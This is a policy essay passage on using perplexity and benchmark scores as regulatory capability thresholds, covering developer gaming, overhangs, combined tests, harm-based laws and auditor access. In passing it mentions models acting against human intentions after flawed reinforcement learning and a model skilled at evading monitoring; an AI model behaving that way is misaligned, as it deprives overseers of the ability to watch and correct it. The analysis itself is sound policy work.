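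### How developers might respond to a limit

Developers have a reason to train for the benchmarks in an index when high scores bring customers, but a limit tied to the score gives them a reason to score low. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan thinks a developer could worsen its loss figure on purpose with almost no downside. Customers never see the loss, so a bad figure wouldn't hurt sales. Public benchmarks are harder to fail on purpose than internal ones, because a low public score makes the product look worse than its rivals.

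A limit on growth gives developers a different incentive, to inflate the starting score. Suppose a model has a real ability of 150, and its developer trains it on problems like those in the index until it scores 155. If the next model has a real ability of 165 and gets no such training, the measured growth is 10 points instead of 15.

Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch the more blatant tricks by reading the pretraining code and looking through the data. The auditors might also give the model some extra training to bring out abilities the company hid. This step resembles the equal preparation in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

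Other cases may have no clear answer. A company might switch from predicting the next token to predicting several at once, or add data that raises its model's loss in a way that is hard to undo, and either change could be an honest research decision.

Developers can also obey a limit and move their effort to whatever it doesn't measure. A limit on pretraining loss makes reinforcement learning more attractive, and Kaplan thinks this could increase the risk that models act against human intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a limit on loss alone wouldn't prevent the development that many of its supporters fear most.

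A pause in building larger models also gives researchers time to find better ways of training them, as Lorica notes in summarising Anthropic's reply. Larsen and colleagues call the stock of unused improvements an overhang. Someone could steal or leak these improvements, or a company could use them all at once when the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better pretraining methods.

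### The case for a rough measure

Despite these objections, Larsen and colleagues support a limit on perplexity, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect people to notice blatant cheating and improve the rule. They consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a concrete number. An overhang does net harm only if the faster progress after the limit ends outweighs the time the limit gained, and the limit might never end abruptly. The proposal is incomplete because progress also happens outside pretraining, which is a reason to add other limits to it.

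That last reply depends on developers and governments adding the other limits. If they treated a perplexity limit as a complete solution, it could crowd out better rules. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think the benefit of establishing a first real standard probably outweighs it.

The strongest argument for measuring ability is that training compute alone can miss capable models. Kaplan reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A definition that covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would exclude them. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who calls perplexity a much better direction than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity falls when a developer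 pretrains more efficiently, even if the amount of compute stays the same.

Mowshowitz also thinks the numbers don't need to be comparable between companies at first, since how they change within one model family matters most early on. This is a good reason to publish the figures now, because a sudden fall in one company's loss is a warning whatever its rivals' losses are. But the argument doesn't justify a common limit, which has to work across companies. And a loss that barely changes is much weaker evidence of safety than a sudden fall is of danger, given how little OpenAI's loss changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

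How accurate a threshold has to be depends on what it triggers. If reaching 143.5 means halting development for months, the 6.5-point margin could cause a long and unnecessary halt. If it means three weeks of specialist tests for hacking and biological weapons, a false alarm wastes three weeks. The general score then works like a cheap medical screening test, where a positive result leads to a better test rather than straight to surgery.

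A low trigger of this kind follows a principle that Westover and Sheffield (2026) apply to computing power in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They want to limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. When it is unclear whether an activity counts toward that limit, they would rather wrongly include it than wrongly exclude it, because companies have an incentive to relabel their work.

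Screening by general score still misses specialised models, because the score doesn't reveal their specialised abilities. A developer or regulator would have to choose some models for closer testing on other grounds, such as training data that contains many hacking exercises.

### Alternatives to one number

#### A profile of abilities

Separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, like Epoch's, would make the hacking model with a general score of 146.5 easy to spot. But each score would rest on less data. If a general score uses 40 benchmarks and a cybersecurity score uses 10 similar ones, the cybersecurity score has twice the random error, so a 7-point interval becomes a 14-point one. The allowance for random error would then have to grow from 3.5 points to 7 to keep the same chance of catching a model at the limit.

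A profile doesn't remove bias between developers either. If all the cybersecurity benchmarks use tools that suit Claude models, Claude models will reach a cybersecurity threshold too early.

#### Separate thresholds for each hazard

The company frameworks already use this approach, and it best suits the harms the commitments are meant to prevent. Evaluators can design the test around the danger, as with the novices and the simulated attack. The test doesn't have to share a factor with anything else, and the distances between scores don't matter as long as evaluators can tell whether the model has crossed the threshold.

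Specialist tests cover only the dangers that somebody has already thought of. A general measure may rise when a model gains an ability that nobody has written a test for, which is part of Pachocki's case for perplexity. Specialist tests also take skilled work and can fall behind the models. The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

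#### Several measures together

When a rule uses several measures, the result depends on how many must reach their limits before the rule applies. Suppose there are four tests for the same danger. Each catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

| The rule applies if | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen test reaches its limit | 70% | 10% |
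| Any of the four does | 99% | 34% |
| At least two do | 92% | 5% |
| All four do | 24% | 0.01% |

Triggering a commitment when at least two of the four tests cross the threshold produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than relying on a single test. The advantage shrinks if the tests share a flaw, for example if all four evaluators used poor scaffolding. If all four tests had to cross the threshold, a developer could cheat by keeping one score low, whereas if any one were enough, the developer would have to keep every score low.

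This reasoning applies when several tests measure the same danger. When each test measures a different danger, reaching the limit on any one has to be enough to trigger the commitment, because a model that is excellent at designing viruses but poor at hacking will reach only one limit. The three measures that Kaplan wants to add to loss mostly cover different dangers. A model that has become good at evading monitoring could be a problem even if its general ability has hardly changed. Lorica similarly argues that the share of development work done by AI, and people's ability to monitor it, deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

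#### Expected harm

A law can also avoid capability scales. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. These measures of harm mean the same thing for every developer, and the rule needs no common factor or human baseline.

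But someone still has to predict the harm, and would probably use capability tests to do it. Requiring the threat to be imminent also means the government would have to act late. A capability threshold can require safeguards months earlier, before anyone can identify who would be harmed or when.

#### Who gets to see the evidence

Most of these alternatives need more information from inside the companies than a public index does. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, while two rival bills would rely on independent organisations.

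METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to disclose the removal. It also found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. A rival asked to stop at a shared limit would have to accept METR's judgement without being able to check those interpretations for itself.
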